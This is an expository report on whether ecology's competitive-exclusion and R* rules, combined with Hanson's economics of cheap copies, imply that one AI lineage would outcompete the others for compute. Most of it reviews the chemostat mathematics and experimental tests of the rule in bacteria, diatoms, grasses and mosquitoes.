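# Resource Competition Among AI Lineages: Does the Cheapest One Win?

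## The question and the argument behind it

The R* ("R-star") rule in ecology predicts that when several species compete for one scarce resource, the species that can subsist on the lowest level of it will exclude the others. That species keeps growing and consuming the resource after the level has fallen too low for the rest. An AI agent, a program that uses a trained model to carry out tasks, also needs computer chips and electricity, which are scarce. If agents had to pay for these out of their own earnings, the rule suggests that the cheapest kind of agent would displace all the others. The question is whether that inference holds.

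Each competing "kind" is a lineage, a group of AI agents descended from one model or design and sharing its costs and abilities. For example, all the agents that run on one company's model form a lineage, and those that run on a rival company's model form another. The definition applies whether people or the agents themselves start the copies.

If one lineage ends up doing most AI work, a flaw in its model affects all its users at once, and its owner controls the supply. If many lineages survive, buyers can switch between them and use one to check another, but no single owner is accountable for them all.

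### What a copy costs

A model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and finding the right numbers takes a lot of computation. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), a study of whether such models can evolve, puts the training of Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, on the order of 10^23 arithmetic operations. Copying the trained model only requires duplicating a file of about 1.2 gigabytes, at two bytes for each of its 0.6 billion weights. The copy has all of the original's abilities without further training.

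Copying a model's file is the only way to reproduce it with little compute. Hintze also tried training a new model on the old one's output, which took about two days on an NVIDIA H200, a chip for AI work. On a set of benchmarks, the new model's margin over chance was roughly a third of the original's.

Copying a model costs almost nothing and happens once, but running the copy costs money every day. Each token (a piece of text that a model reads or writes) requires new computation on a chip that could have been doing something else. Hintze estimates that renting one H200 for two days costs $100 to $200, so an agent with a chip to itself would have to earn $50 to $100 a day to cover the rent. The cost per agent is lower when many agents share a chip and higher when a model is large enough to need several. An owner therefore gains by starting another copy whenever its expected earnings exceed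 its running costs.

### Why copies would multiply until they barely cover their costs

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the consequences of this long before such agents existed. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined "uploads", computer models of particular human brains, detailed enough to do the person's job. In one example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She might agree if the copy's wages would cover some minimum standard of living, even if the copy began in debt for its own hardware, provided the wages also covered the repayments.

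Every copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes the wage down. Uploads keep copying themselves until the wage falls to the minimum they will accept, so the wage ends up near the lowest that any upload lawyer will accept. By then there are more lawyers in total, but many of the earlier ones have lost their jobs. Hanson expects a large fraction of the lawyers to be copies of the upload with the lowest minimum. According to a footnote, these wages are per product, not per hour, so a fast worker on expensive hardware can still be the cheapest.

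Hanson later gave the wage floor as a sum, in an interview with Gizmodo. In symbols chosen here, it is

w = h + T/n + e

where h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T the cost of training for the job, n the number of trained copies, and e whatever extra it takes to get two productive "ems" (Hanson's later word for uploads) to compete for that kind of job. Take a training cost of $1 million, purely for illustration. Ten copies would have to recover $100,000 each, and a million copies only $1 each. For a numerous lineage, then, hardware is nearly the whole cost. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) draws the same conclusion in a passage that Bryan Caplan quoted in a review on Econlib, and attaches two conditions to it: enough ems must be willing to copy themselves, and they must not have organised to avoid competing with one another.

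A formal version appears in a growth model by Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Investors there can put their next dollar into ordinary computers or into machine workers, so the two must pay equally well. That condition fixes the wage of a machine worker:

wage = (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × price of the computer

If computer prices halve every two years, they fall at a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year. With interest at 5 percent (again an illustration), a $10,000 machine has to earn about $4,000 a year. Two years later, a new machine costs $5,000 and the wage has also halved. Strong demand for labour does not stop the wage from falling, because investors respond by building more workers. Hanson calls the outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink towards subsistence when population can outgrow output.

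The part of this argument that depends on cheap copying carries over well to AI agents, which are not copies of anybody's brain. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argues that the first machine mind might cost many billions of dollars and the millionth copy perhaps thousands, so people would train a few intensively and copy the best. The lawyer's judgement about whether a life is worth living does not carry over. For an agent without such preferences, the minimum is whatever its owner needs to cover the bill.

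However, lineages could all just break even without one of them excluding the rest. Fifty lineages could survive this way, each the cheapest in its own trade. The growth model treats machine workers as interchangeable, so it predicts a wage but not the number of lineages. In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that if the earliest uploads had a strong head start, copies of the first few dozen might fill almost all the labour niches. He also acknowledges that a large family of near-identical minds may do badly in trades where creativity is valued. In the long run, he expects the winners to be the lineages that earn the best long-term return on their spending, including spending on new skills and rest, rather than simply the most frugal.

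### Competitive exclusion and the five-step argument

Getting from low wages to a single survivor requires another idea, which ecology provides. In experiments published in 1934, the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* together on a steady supply of food. *P. caudatum* led at first, but *P. aurelia* recovered and drove it extinct without fighting, by eating the food it needed. When Gause changed the conditions, *P. caudatum* could survive. The general principle is competitive exclusion, which holds that two species cannot coexist indefinitely at constant numbers on the same limiting resource. A resource is limiting in this sense if its supply holds both populations back and their use makes it scarcer. Given enough time, even a slight advantage lets one species displace the other. *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured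 resource* (2026) states the principle in similar terms and immediately adds its main difficulty, that biologists frequently observe competitors coexisting, often because they use the resource in different ways.

Gause's principle says that somebody loses. The R* rule says who. As *Periodic temporal environmental variations induce coexistence in resource competition models* (2022) puts it for a constant environment, the survivor is the species with the lowest equilibrium resource level, so the best strategy is to make the most of each unit of the resource. Put together with Hanson's economics, this gives an argument in five steps:

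1. AI lineages grow by acquiring resources.
2. One resource limits them all.
3. The lineage that subsists on the least of that resource makes it too scarce for the others.
4. That lineage is the one with the lowest cost per unit of work, a unit being one task completed to the standard the buyer requires.
5. So one lineage remains.

Nobody appears to have advanced all five steps together. The first is close to Hanson's picture of copies that pay for further copies, and the third is the R* rule itself. The second is an assumption about the world that even people who share Hanson's general outlook do not obviously grant. Matthew Barnett, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in January 2025, argued that AI could push human wages below subsistence. Barnett thought the scarce factor might be physical capital in the short term and "fundamental resources like land and energy" in the long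 run, which is more than one resource. The fourth step translates a biological quantity into a commercial one, which is easy to overlook because "cheap" and "frugal" seem similar. A lineage that needs few chips per task might still have to charge more than its rivals, for instance if it pays more for each chip.

The conclusion concerns lineages and puts no limit on the number of agents. A world with one surviving lineage could contain billions of copies.

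### Exclusion in recent writing on AI

Several writers have applied competitive exclusion to AI, mostly with humans as the other competitor. Hintze begins by suggesting that if two species cannot share a niche, AI might be a rival to humanity. Hintze writes that "we cannot answer" whether the two do share a niche, and turns to the prior question of whether language models can evolve at all. Hintze finds that tiny ones can, but judges that lineages of large models competing for compute and energy are "still far off", because exact copies of a weight file never vary and copying by teaching takes too many resources.

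That judgement is about Darwinian evolution, in which new variants arise as the replicators copy themselves. Exclusion can happen without new variants. Gause's two *Paramecium* species differed from the start, so one could eliminate the other without either mutating. AI lineages already differ in cost because different companies built them. Whether AI could also evolve outside human direction is a separate dispute.

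One of Hintze's experiments bears on the idea that the lineage needing the least compute wins. Each of 100 very small models received a compute budget of 40 trillion operations per generation. A model spent part of this on its own training and the rest on offspring, at one trillion operations each. A random draw from all the offspring filled the next generation's 100 places. The original design spent 15.6 trillion operations on training and left 24 offspring, of which only 2 were exact copies. A mutant in the second generation spent more on training, 18.5 trillion, and left only 21 offspring, but 12 were exact copies. Its mutation spread through the whole population. A further mutation then reduced training to 14.5 trillion, and 21 of the 25 offspring were exact copies. Dividing the budget by the number of exact copies gives about 20 trillion operations per exact copy for the original, 3.3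 trillion for the first mutant and 1.9 trillion for the second.

So a design that used more compute for training beat one that used less, because more of what it produced was usable. In an earlier run, Hintze had weighted the draw of parents only by how little compute their training used. A broken mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent draws in generation 17, its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in generation 18. These results are a good reason for the fourth step to count completed tasks instead of tokens or attempts. They don't test the third step, because each model had its own budget and couldn't make compute scarcer for another.

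Ugo Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay credited to Bardi "with Claude", takes exclusion more literally. Bardi argues that AIs would run on solar power and that solar panels compete with farms for land, so humans risk "being paneled out". Trees shade out grass wherever they can grow, but grass survives beyond the treeline, and Bardi suggests that humans could likewise keep the land where panels do poorly. Such land includes wet tropical forest, areas under monsoon cloud and latitudes above about 60 degrees. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of ice-free land is bad for panels and decent for people. Orbit is better for AIs than the ground, with 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre around the clock, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground.

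Bardi concedes that people could cover the poorer land with panels anyway, so the treeline holds only if scarce minerals make that wasteful. The treeline would also do little to separate one AI lineage from another, since all of them would compete for the same deserts and orbits. Bardi mentions a closer parallel, the victory of VHS over Betamax in the videocassette market, and says that the most efficient system wins. But the essay gives no measure of efficiency that could predict the winner.

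Exclusion can also end with the loser moving elsewhere. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026), learning agents compete in rounds, and only the best performer in each round gets to learn from it. The agents come to specialise in different conditions, which the paper likens to competitive exclusion. The pressure to specialise comes from this training procedure rather than from a resource that the winners use up. Hanson has questioned whether lineages will stay distinct enough to exclude each other. The blog post *Envisioning Artificial Life* predicts "more like one big civ-wide species", in which designers borrow parts from everywhere.

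*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct use of ecological models, deriving three indicators of AI risk from population and ecosystem models for use in governance. A search found no published R* for AI lineages, meaning a formula for the lowest resource level at which a lineage could maintain its numbers. This report therefore adapts R* to AI lineages using ecological theory and the economics of running agents, and any errors in the adaptation are the report's own, not the ecologists' or Hanson's.

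## R*: the lowest resource level a competitor can live on

The third step of the argument is that the lineage that can live on the lowest resource level makes the resource too scarce for the rest. This step comes from a model that biologists built for microbes in a laboratory vessel. The model has only a handful of quantities, and R* follows from them in a few lines of algebra.

### The model

Gause described competition with equations that include a coefficient for how much one species reduces another's growth, but not the food they compete for. Tilman (1980), in *Resources*, objected that such equations describe competition without explaining it, so Gause had to rely on intuition to estimate the effect of harmful substances on two competing yeasts. Hsu (1993), in *Models in Microbial Ecology and Related Problems in Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations*, adds that nobody can measure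 the coefficients before the species compete. A resource model uses numbers measured by growing each species alone, so a biologist can predict the winner before the two species meet.

Tilman counts something as a resource only if the population consumes it. Warmth can make algae grow faster, but the algae do not consume it, so it is not a resource in this sense.

The standard setting is the chemostat, a stirred vessel with a constant inflow and an equal overflow. As Hsu describes it, the inflow supplies one nutrient in limited amounts and everything else the microbes need in abundance. The overflow carries away microbes and unused nutrient. Ecologists treat the vessel as a laboratory version of a very simple lake.

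Each individual in a population produces new individuals at the rate

growth rate = r R / (K + R)

and the population as a whole changes at the rate

dN/dt = [r R / (K + R) − m] N

The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the size of the population.
- R is the level of the resource in the vessel at that moment, counting only what nobody has yet consumed.
- r is the maximum growth rate, which the population approaches when the resource is plentiful.
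- K is the half-saturation constant, the resource level at which the population grows at half its maximum rate.
- m is the loss rate, the share of the population that dies or leaves in the overflow per unit of time.

Each population has its own r, K and m. When the resource is scarce, growth rises almost in proportion to R, with a slope of r/K. When it is plentiful, growth levels off near r, because individuals can only process the resource so fast.

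The resource has an equation too:

dR/dt = D(S − R) − consumption by all populations

Here S is the level of the resource in the inflow, and D is the share of the vessel's contents that the inflow replaces per unit of time. If nothing consumed the resource, its level would settle at S. Each population consumes a fixed amount, q, for every new individual it produces. The populations affect one another only by lowering R.

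### The formula

A population holds steady when its growth rate equals its loss rate:

r R / (K + R) = m

Multiplying both sides by K + R gives r R = m K + m R. Collecting the terms in R gives R (r − m) = m K, and so

R* = K m / (r − m)

The population grows above this level and shrinks below it. Mathematicians often call R* the break-even concentration. The formula only makes sense if r is larger than m, because a population that loses members faster than it can ever replace them dies out at any resource level.

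R* can be measured directly, without knowing r, K or m. LibreTexts' *Resource competition* gives the example of a greenhouse with 20 pots of sterile, nutrient-free soil, each given a different amount of nitrogen fertiliser. Plants die in the pots with too little and thrive in those with more. The amount at which they just survive is their R* for nitrogen. Very large amounts poison the plants. The saturating curve leaves this out, which is reasonable for most purposes according to LibreTexts, since populations usually keep a resource scarce by using it.

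### Why the lowest R* wins

If a population with an R* of 5 lives alone in a vessel whose inflow has a much higher resource level, the level in the vessel settles at 5. While the level is above 5, the population grows and consumes more, which brings the level down. If the level falls below 5, the population shrinks and consumes less, so the level rises again.

Now add a few individuals of another population, with an R* of 3:

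1. At a level of 5, the newcomers have more than they need to break even, so they multiply.
2. Their consumption comes on top of the residents' consumption and pushes the level below 5.
3. The residents can no longer replace their losses, and they start to decline.
4. The newcomers go on growing until the level reaches 3. The residents cannot live at that level, so they continue to decline until none are left.

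If the population with the R* of 3 had been there first, it would have held the resource level at 3, and the population that needs 5 would have shrunk from the day it arrived. The textbook chapter *Competition* notes that this result is also called the "pessimization principle", because the winner is the population that leaves the least of the resource behind.

The two populations also cannot both stay at constant numbers in the same vessel, because one would need the resource level to be exactly 5 and the other exactly 3. *Noise-induced Extinction in Hierarchical Food Webs* (2026) uses this contradiction to rule out coexistence between two consumers of one resource.

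So far we have assumed that one population settled before the other arrived. Proving that the lowest R* wins among any number of populations, whatever their starting sizes, is harder. Rapaport and Veruete (2017), in *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat*, credit the first mathematical theorem and proof to Hsu, Hubbell and Waltman in 1977. The 1977 proof covers populations that have the saturating growth curve above and share the same loss rate. In 1978 Hsu extended the result to populations with different loss rates, so that each can have its own m in the formula for R*.

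Rapaport and Veruete's own proof is easier to follow. It covers any growth curves that rise with the resource, provided every population has the same loss rate and the overflow removes unused resource at that rate too. If we measure each population by the resource that went into its members, the unused resource and the populations add up to a total that approaches S, whatever the starting numbers. Once that total has settled, the populations can grow overall only if the unused resource shrinks.

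If the resource level is above the highest R* in the vessel, every population is growing, so the level must fall. If it is below the lowest R*, every population is shrinking, so the level must rise. The level therefore eventually enters the range between the lowest and highest R*, give or take a small margin, and stays there. Anywhere in that range, the population with the lowest R* grows faster than the one with the highest, so the ratio of the weakest competitor to the strongest falls toward zero by at least some fixed percentage per day. Once the weakest competitor is effectively gone, the same reasoning applies to the weakest of those that remain, and so on until only the population with the lowest R* is left.

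The strongest competitor eventually wins as long as it is present at the start, however small its numbers. Starting numbers do affect how long this takes. Rapaport and Veruete stress that other populations may take the lead along the way, even several times, because growth curves can cross.

The mathematics remains incomplete for the case that combines arbitrary rising growth curves with different loss rates. *Global dynamics of the chemostat with variable yields* (2010) describes this case as a major problem, open for more than thirty years, and Rapaport and Veruete still listed it as open. Simulations with a constant q had always produced exclusion. The gap does not affect the formula above, since Hsu's 1978 theorem covers saturating curves.

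### Tilman's part

Ecologists usually name the rule after Tilman, although the 1977 theorem came before the work they cite for it. Tilman's 1980 article is mainly about competition for two resources. It introduces a graph with one resource on each axis and a zero-growth line for each species, which marks the combinations of resource levels at which that species' population neither grows nor shrinks. If two species' lines never touch or cross, the species whose line is closer to the origin displaces the other in every habitat where either could live.

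With a single resource, each species' zero-growth line becomes a point on one axis, its R*. Two points cannot cross, so unless they coincide, one species is always the better competitor. Zero-growth lines can cross, which allows coexistence, only when there are at least two resources.

*Resource Competition and Community Structure* (Tilman, 1982) developed the theory at book length, mostly for plants, to explain why there are so many kinds of plants and animals. It is the best-known source for the rule that a single competitor wins. Tilman later recalled that Stephen Hubbell, one of the three researchers who proved the 1977 theorem, was the first to guide the thesis work that led to the theory.

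### A worked example

The table compares two populations, with growth and losses measured per day. Population A has a maximum growth rate of 1.0 and a half-saturation constant of 10. Population B has a lower maximum growth rate, 0.3, but also a lower half-saturation constant, 1. Wherever the table gives a population an R*, the inflow is rich enough for that population to live alone.

| Loss rate, same for both | R* of A | R* of B | Winner |
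|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.20 | B |
| 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.50 | B |
| 0.20 | 2.50 | 2.00 | B |
| 0.25 | 3.33 | 5.00 | A |
| 0.29 | 4.08 | 29.00 | A |
| 0.30 | 4.29 | cannot survive | A |

At a loss rate of 0.10, B wins, even though A grows about three times as fast when the resource is plentiful. B draws the resource down to 0.5, where A's growth rate is 0.5/10.5, or about 0.048 a day. That is less than half its loss rate, so A's numbers halve about every 13 days.

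At a loss rate of 0.25 a day, the result reverses. A holds the resource level at 3.33, where B shrinks because it grows at only about 0.231 a day. The loss rate is the only thing that has changed, since each population has the same r and K as before.

The two R* values are equal at a loss rate of 2/9, or about 0.22, and the ranking reverses there. The growth curves cross at the same point, at a resource level of about 2.86. B grows faster below that level, and A grows faster above it. When losses are low, a population can break even on slow growth, so competition plays out at low resource levels, where B does better. High losses favor A because a population then needs fast growth to break even, and the resource level has to stay high enough to support it.

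A reversal like this requires growth curves that cross. If growth rose in proportion to the resource, each curve would be a straight line through the origin, and two such lines would meet only there. The population with the steeper line would then win at every shared loss rate.

Loss rates can differ. If A still loses 0.10 a day but B, being more fragile, loses 0.20, their R* values are 1.11 and 2.00, and A wins. With A's loss rate fixed at 0.10, B keeps its advantage only while its own is below about 0.16. R* therefore depends on durability as much as on the ability to grow at low resource levels.

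The example also shows that an early lead can be misleading. Suppose that the loss rate is 0.10, the resource level in the inflow is 100, and the two populations start in a fresh vessel at equal, tiny numbers. Each individual of either population contains one unit of resource. At first, A grows at about 0.8 a day after losses, and B at about 0.2. Within a week A outnumbers B by nearly thirty to one. By then A has used up most of the resource, and the level soon drops to about 1.1, where A only just replaces its losses but B gains almost 6 percent a day. A is still ahead after a month, but B draws level after about nine weeks, and before the year is over A has fallen to less than a millionth of B's numbers.

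### What R* does not measure

Maximum growth rate is a poor guide to competitive strength, as the example shows, though the two are easily confused. The ratio of maximum growth to losses is no better. At a loss rate of 0.10, this ratio is 10 for A and 3 for B, yet A still loses. *Competition* makes the same point for saturating curves in general, because the ratio describes a population with unlimited resources, while the outcome is decided when resources are short.

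R* does not depend on yield, even though yield seems to be exactly what "frugal" ought to mean. In biology, yield is the number of new individuals a population makes from one unit of resource. It is 1/q in the symbols used here, and q does not appear in the formula for R*. If two populations have identical growth curves and loss rates, but one uses two units of resource per new individual and the other uses one, they have the same R* and neither excludes the other. The population with the higher yield leaves more of the resource unused, but what it leaves is equally available to both.

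Yield does matter if it changes the growth curve. In Hsu's version of the model, growth is yield times consumption. If B made twice as many offspring from each unit of resource while eating just as fast, its maximum growth rate would double to 0.6. At a loss rate of 0.10, its R* would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. If B instead ate half as fast and grew at the same rate as before, its R* would stay at 0.5. So efficiency helps a competitor only if the competitor uses the savings to grow faster. The same condition would apply to an AI lineage with a low cost per task, which is one reason to treat the fourth step of the argument with care.

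Population size is also separate from R*. In a chemostat where the overflow is the only source of losses, a population living alone levels off at

N = (S − R*) / q

Suppose the loss rate is 0.10, the inflow has a resource level of 10, and each individual of A takes one unit of resource while each individual of B takes two. Alone, A would reach a population of about 8.9 and B would reach only 4.75. When the two compete, B still eliminates A, although the vessel then holds about half as many individuals as A could have maintained alone.

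By the same formula, raising the inflow level from 10 to 100 increases B's final population from 4.75 to 49.75. The unused resource still settles at 0.5 because B's population grows until it uses up the extra supply, so A is no better off. Supply changes which populations survive only if it falls below 0.5, where neither can live. Between 0.5 and 1.11, A could not survive even without B. Above 1.11, A could live alone, but B excludes it.

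In a simulation in *Competition for resources*, the stronger competitor takes over under both a poor and a richer resource supply. Each run begins with no food in the system, a large population of the weaker competitor and a small population of the stronger one. With the poor supply, the weaker competitor dies out because it could not have survived there even without competition, and the stronger one grows later. With the richer supply, the weaker competitor survives for a while before it declines.

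### What the rule assumes

The rule requires a single limiting resource. A chemostat meets this condition because the experimenter supplies everything else in excess. If a second resource also runs short, a different resource can limit each of two populations, and both may persist.

The supply also has to be steady and well mixed, so that every individual faces the same resource level at the same moment. Hsu's survey describes how two populations can coexist in a chain of connected vessels with different nutrient levels, or under a supply that rises and falls regularly, for some sizes and speeds of the swings. Calculations suggest that coexistence in the chain becomes more likely as the number of vessels increases. The worked example suggests why variation can allow coexistence. A grows faster than B when the resource is plentiful, and B grows faster when it is scarce, so variation can favor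 A in some places or at some times and B in others.

The populations must compete only by depleting the resource. They cannot poison, attack or help one another, and crowding cannot slow their growth in any other way. Hsu describes a model in which an inhibitor, such as an antibiotic, flows into the vessel along with the nutrient. One population is sensitive to the inhibitor, while the other is resistant and removes it from the water. Under some conditions the two coexist in repeating cycles, because the resistant population removes enough of the inhibitor for the sensitive one to survive.

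The R* rule assumes that each competitor's traits stay fixed. If r, K or m changes during the contest, so does R*, and the ranking may change with it. The rule still applies when a mutant appears, because the mutant counts as another competitor. If its R* is lower than the resident's, it takes over and leaves the resource scarcer. *Global dynamics of the chemostat with variable yields* relaxes part of the fixed-trait assumption by letting the amount of resource per new individual vary, and proves that exclusion still holds for a large class of growth curves and yields.

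Finally, exclusion needs enough time. In the equations a population can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero, but a real population of three individuals may die out by chance, even if it is the stronger competitor. In *Noise-induced Extinction in Hierarchical Food Webs*, random fluctuations can wipe out even a population that has already excluded its rival. Exclusion is also slow when the competitors' R* values are close. At a loss rate of 0.10, A takes about 264 days at B's R* to shrink to a millionth of its size. At a loss rate of 0.22, where A's R* is 2.82 and B's is 2.75, the same decline takes almost nine years. If the loss rate rose to 0.23 during those years, A would become the stronger competitor and begin to recover.

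## How well the rule has predicted winners in experiments

To test the R* rule fairly, a biologist has to predict which species will win before mixing them, because anyone can explain the result afterward by calling the winner the better competitor.

Biologists predict the winner from the R* of each species grown alone. They either calculate R* from the species' growth curve and the planned loss rate, or let the population settle and measure how much of the resource remains.

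### Contests over one nutrient

Stephen Hansen and Stephen Hubbell's *Single-Nutrient Microbial Competition* (1980) reports three contests between bacteria in chemostats, with the amino acid tryptophan as the scarce resource. The first set *Escherichia coli* against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. *Pseudomonas* had the higher maximum growth rate, 0.91 an hour against 0.81, but its half-saturation constant was about a hundred times as high. At a loss rate of 0.06 an hour, the formula gives an R* of 0.24 micrograms per litre for *E. coli* and about 22 for *Pseudomonas*, so the rule predicted that *E. coli* would win, and it did.

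The second contest was between two strains of *E. coli* with the same half-saturation constant but different maximum growth rates, 0.68 and 0.96 per hour. The faster strain had the lower R*, and it won. For the third contest, Hansen and Hubbell used the same two strains and added a low dose of an antibiotic that slowed only the faster one, until the two R* values were almost equal. Both strains then persisted. This is unusually good evidence for the rule, because the exclusion stopped when the experimenters nearly removed the difference in R*.

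Temperature can also change the ranking. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* (1981) describes contests for scarce silicate between *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna* at temperatures from 8 to 24°C. Both are diatoms, single-celled algae with silica shells. Measurements on each species alone predicted that *Asterionella* would win below 20°C and *Synedra* above it, and both predictions were correct.

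The growth measurements show why. *Synedra* had a half-saturation constant of about 5 micromoles of silicate per litre at every temperature. *Asterionella*'s was 2.1 up to 13°C but rose to 10 at 24°C, and its maximum growth rate fell from 0.8 a day to 0.66. If we assume a loss rate of 0.2 a day for illustration and ignore a small threshold term in the fitted curves, *Asterionella*'s R* is about 0.7 at 13°C and 4.3 at 24°C, while *Synedra*'s is about 1.8 at both. R* values measured under one set of conditions may therefore give the wrong winner under another.

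At 20°C, the measurements showed no significant difference between the two, but *Synedra* won from every starting mixture. The measurements may have been too coarse to detect a small difference that was enough to decide the outcome.

### Contests over two nutrients

Tilman's best-known experiments, from 1977, used *Asterionella* and another diatom, *Cyclotella meneghiniana*, with both silicate and phosphate in limited supply. *Asterionella* could live on less phosphate and *Cyclotella* on less silicate, so the predicted winner depended on which nutrient was scarcer.

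Tilman later set out the predictions for a loss rate of 0.25 a day, roughly 30 percent of either species' maximum growth rate. At that rate, *Asterionella* needs 1.9 micromoles of silicate per litre to break even, and *Cyclotella* needs 0.2 of phosphate. *Asterionella* consumes 87 units of silicate for each unit of phosphate, and *Cyclotella* only 6.2. To predict the result for a given inflow, subtract the break-even levels from the supply and divide what is left of the silicate by what is left of the phosphate:

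(silicate supply − 1.9) / (phosphate supply − 0.2)

If the ratio of silicate to phosphate is above 87, phosphate limits both species and *Asterionella* should win. If it is below 6.2, silicate limits both and *Cyclotella* should win. Between those values, silicate limits *Asterionella*, phosphate limits *Cyclotella*, and the two should coexist. One inflow contained 15 micromoles of silicate and 9.8 of phosphate, a ratio well below 6.2, and *Cyclotella* took over as predicted. Tilman also found close agreement between predictions and results for the other supplies.

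Tilman also applied the model to Lake Michigan. Although the model was built from laboratory cultures, it explained over 70 percent of the variance in the two species' relative abundance along a natural nutrient gradient. But Tilman had to assume that, in the lake, both species died at the same rate and nutrient levels were close to steady.

A larger set of contests gave more mixed results. In *Tests of Resource Competition Theory Using Four Species of Lake Michigan Algae*, Tilman (1981) paired four diatoms in every combination and reported that the outcomes "often agreed" with the theory. *Tabellaria flocculosa*, which competes poorly for silicate and has no advantage in competing for phosphate, lost to each of the other three at every ratio of silicate to phosphate, as predicted. *Asterionella* and *Fragilaria crotonensis* had identical silicate requirements and coexisted at every ratio.

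When both species persist through an experiment, that proves little, because one species can take longer than the experiment lasts to exclude another with a nearly equal R*. Even if their R* values are the same, neither species tends to recover when it becomes rare, so their coexistence is not stable.

An experimenter can also overlook a second resource. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* (2019) describes two species of North Sea plankton grown in chemostats short of either nitrogen or phosphorus. Their R* values for the nutrients gave neither species a clear advantage. They coexisted because they used different colours of light, so the light served as more than one resource.

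### Grasses on poor soil

Outdoor tests take much longer. In *Competition Among Grasses Along a Nitrogen Gradient*, Wedin and Tilman (1993) grew four perennial grasses alone and in pairs for five years on soils ranging from pure sand to pure black soil, and added nitrogen fertiliser to some additional plots. They started each pair in three ways. They sowed both species together, sowed each species into a year-old stand of the other, and grew the two in neighbouring stands separated by a divider, which they removed after a year so the species could mingle.

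Wedin and Tilman measured each grass's R* as the nitrogen left in the soil where it grew alone. They grew these single-species plots alongside the contests, so the measurements were independent of the results but did not all come before them. Plants take up nitrogen as both nitrate and ammonium, and they measured both. The table gives the results on the unfertilised soils.

| Pair | Less nitrate left when alone | Less ammonium left when alone | Result by year five |
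|---|---|---|---|
| Little bluestem and Kentucky bluegrass | Little bluestem | Little bluestem | Little bluestem displaced or greatly reduced its rival |
| Little bluestem and quackgrass | Little bluestem | Little bluestem | Little bluestem displaced or greatly reduced its rival |
| Quackgrass and rough bentgrass | Quackgrass | No difference | Quackgrass displaced or greatly reduced its rival |
| Kentucky bluegrass and quackgrass | No difference | The two differed | Neither displaced the other |

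Nitrate predicted all four results. Ammonium would have failed to predict the last two, so the success depends partly on identifying which form of nitrogen the grasses were competing for. Still, the starting conditions made no difference to which grass won on these soils. If being there first had let an established grass keep nitrogen from a newcomer, the seed invasions should have turned out differently from the plots where both species started together.

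The prediction failed in the fertilised plots. Little bluestem, the winner on poor soil, lost biomass in competition with both Kentucky bluegrass and quackgrass. The extra nitrogen produced so much growth and dead litter that little light reached the ground, and light became the scarce resource. After five years, the result for three of the four pairs now depended on how the contest had started. Only quackgrass against rough bentgrass had the same winner regardless of the start.

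This is partly because a tall plant intercepts light before it reaches a short one, whereas the roots of both species draw on the same pool of soil nitrate. A seedling under an established stand may die in the shade even if it could live on less light than the plants above it. Wedin and Tilman could not rule out this kind of pre-emption, in which the plant that holds a resource first keeps it from rivals.

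Even where nitrogen is scarce, the strongest competitor for it does not exclude every other species. In a six-year field experiment by Fargione, Tilman and Sage (2005), little bluestem excluded species that grew at the same time of year and rooted at the same depth, but coexisted with species that differed in both respects. Little bluestem reduced soil nitrate most in midseason and near the surface, which left more for plants that grew earlier or later, or rooted deeper. A single R* for nitrogen averages over these differences in season and depth.

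### How many tests the rule has passed

In 2005 Thomas Miller and colleagues published a review of 1,333 papers that cited Tilman's 1980 article or 1982 book. They found well-designed tests in only 26 studies, about 2 percent. Those studies contained 42 tests of the theory's predictions, and about three-quarters supported it.

The prediction that the dominant species changes with the resource ratio passed 13 of 16 tests. For the R* rule itself, the reviewers counted eight papers in favour and five against. Most of the other predictions, especially those about supply and consumption rates, were tested too few times to support a general conclusion.

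*Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R* Concept* (2007), a comment by Wilson and colleagues, disputed the five failures after re-examining the same 13 papers. The group, which already knew some of the disputed studies, concluded that 12 papers supported the R* prediction and that the other did not meet the conditions for a proper test. They added that the review had missed many more successful tests in the literature on microbes and aquatic life.

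In their reply, *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis*, Miller, Burns and colleagues (2007) repeated that most well-conducted experiments support the theory, but that there are few of them and most took place in laboratories or small artificial ecosystems. The two sides disagreed less about the theory than about how to count the tests. There are so few papers that reclassifying five of them raises the success rate from 62 percent to 100 percent of the valid tests. The higher figure should be treated with some caution, because it is easier to find a flaw in a test after seeing it fail.

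*Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities*, a later paper, cites a broader finding by Wilson and colleagues that 23 of 25 studies on phytoplankton (drifting algae and bacteria that live by photosynthesis) strongly supported the theory. The same paper cautions that biologists know much less about how well R* predicts winners in natural communities, where conditions vary.

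### Why most of the evidence comes from microbes

Microbes are convenient partly because they reproduce quickly. In a chemostat with a loss rate of 0.25 a day, the cells in a steady population of diatoms divide about ten times a month. Perennial grasses go through far fewer generations in five years. Experimenters can also control the loss rate and the nutrients much more easily in a chemostat than in a field.

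Few tests of the rule have used animals. Murrell and Juliano (2012), in *Competitive Abilities in Experimental Microcosms Are Accurately Predicted by a Demographic Index*, attribute this to the difficulty of keeping populations until they reach a steady state and of measuring growth in species with long or complicated life cycles. To work around this, they raised a single generation of each of three mosquito species on different amounts of detritus. They used survival and development to estimate how fast each population would grow, then used those growth rates to estimate the amount of detritus at which growth would stop. This substitute for R* accurately predicted the mosquitoes' competitive abilities without requiring any population to reach a steady state.

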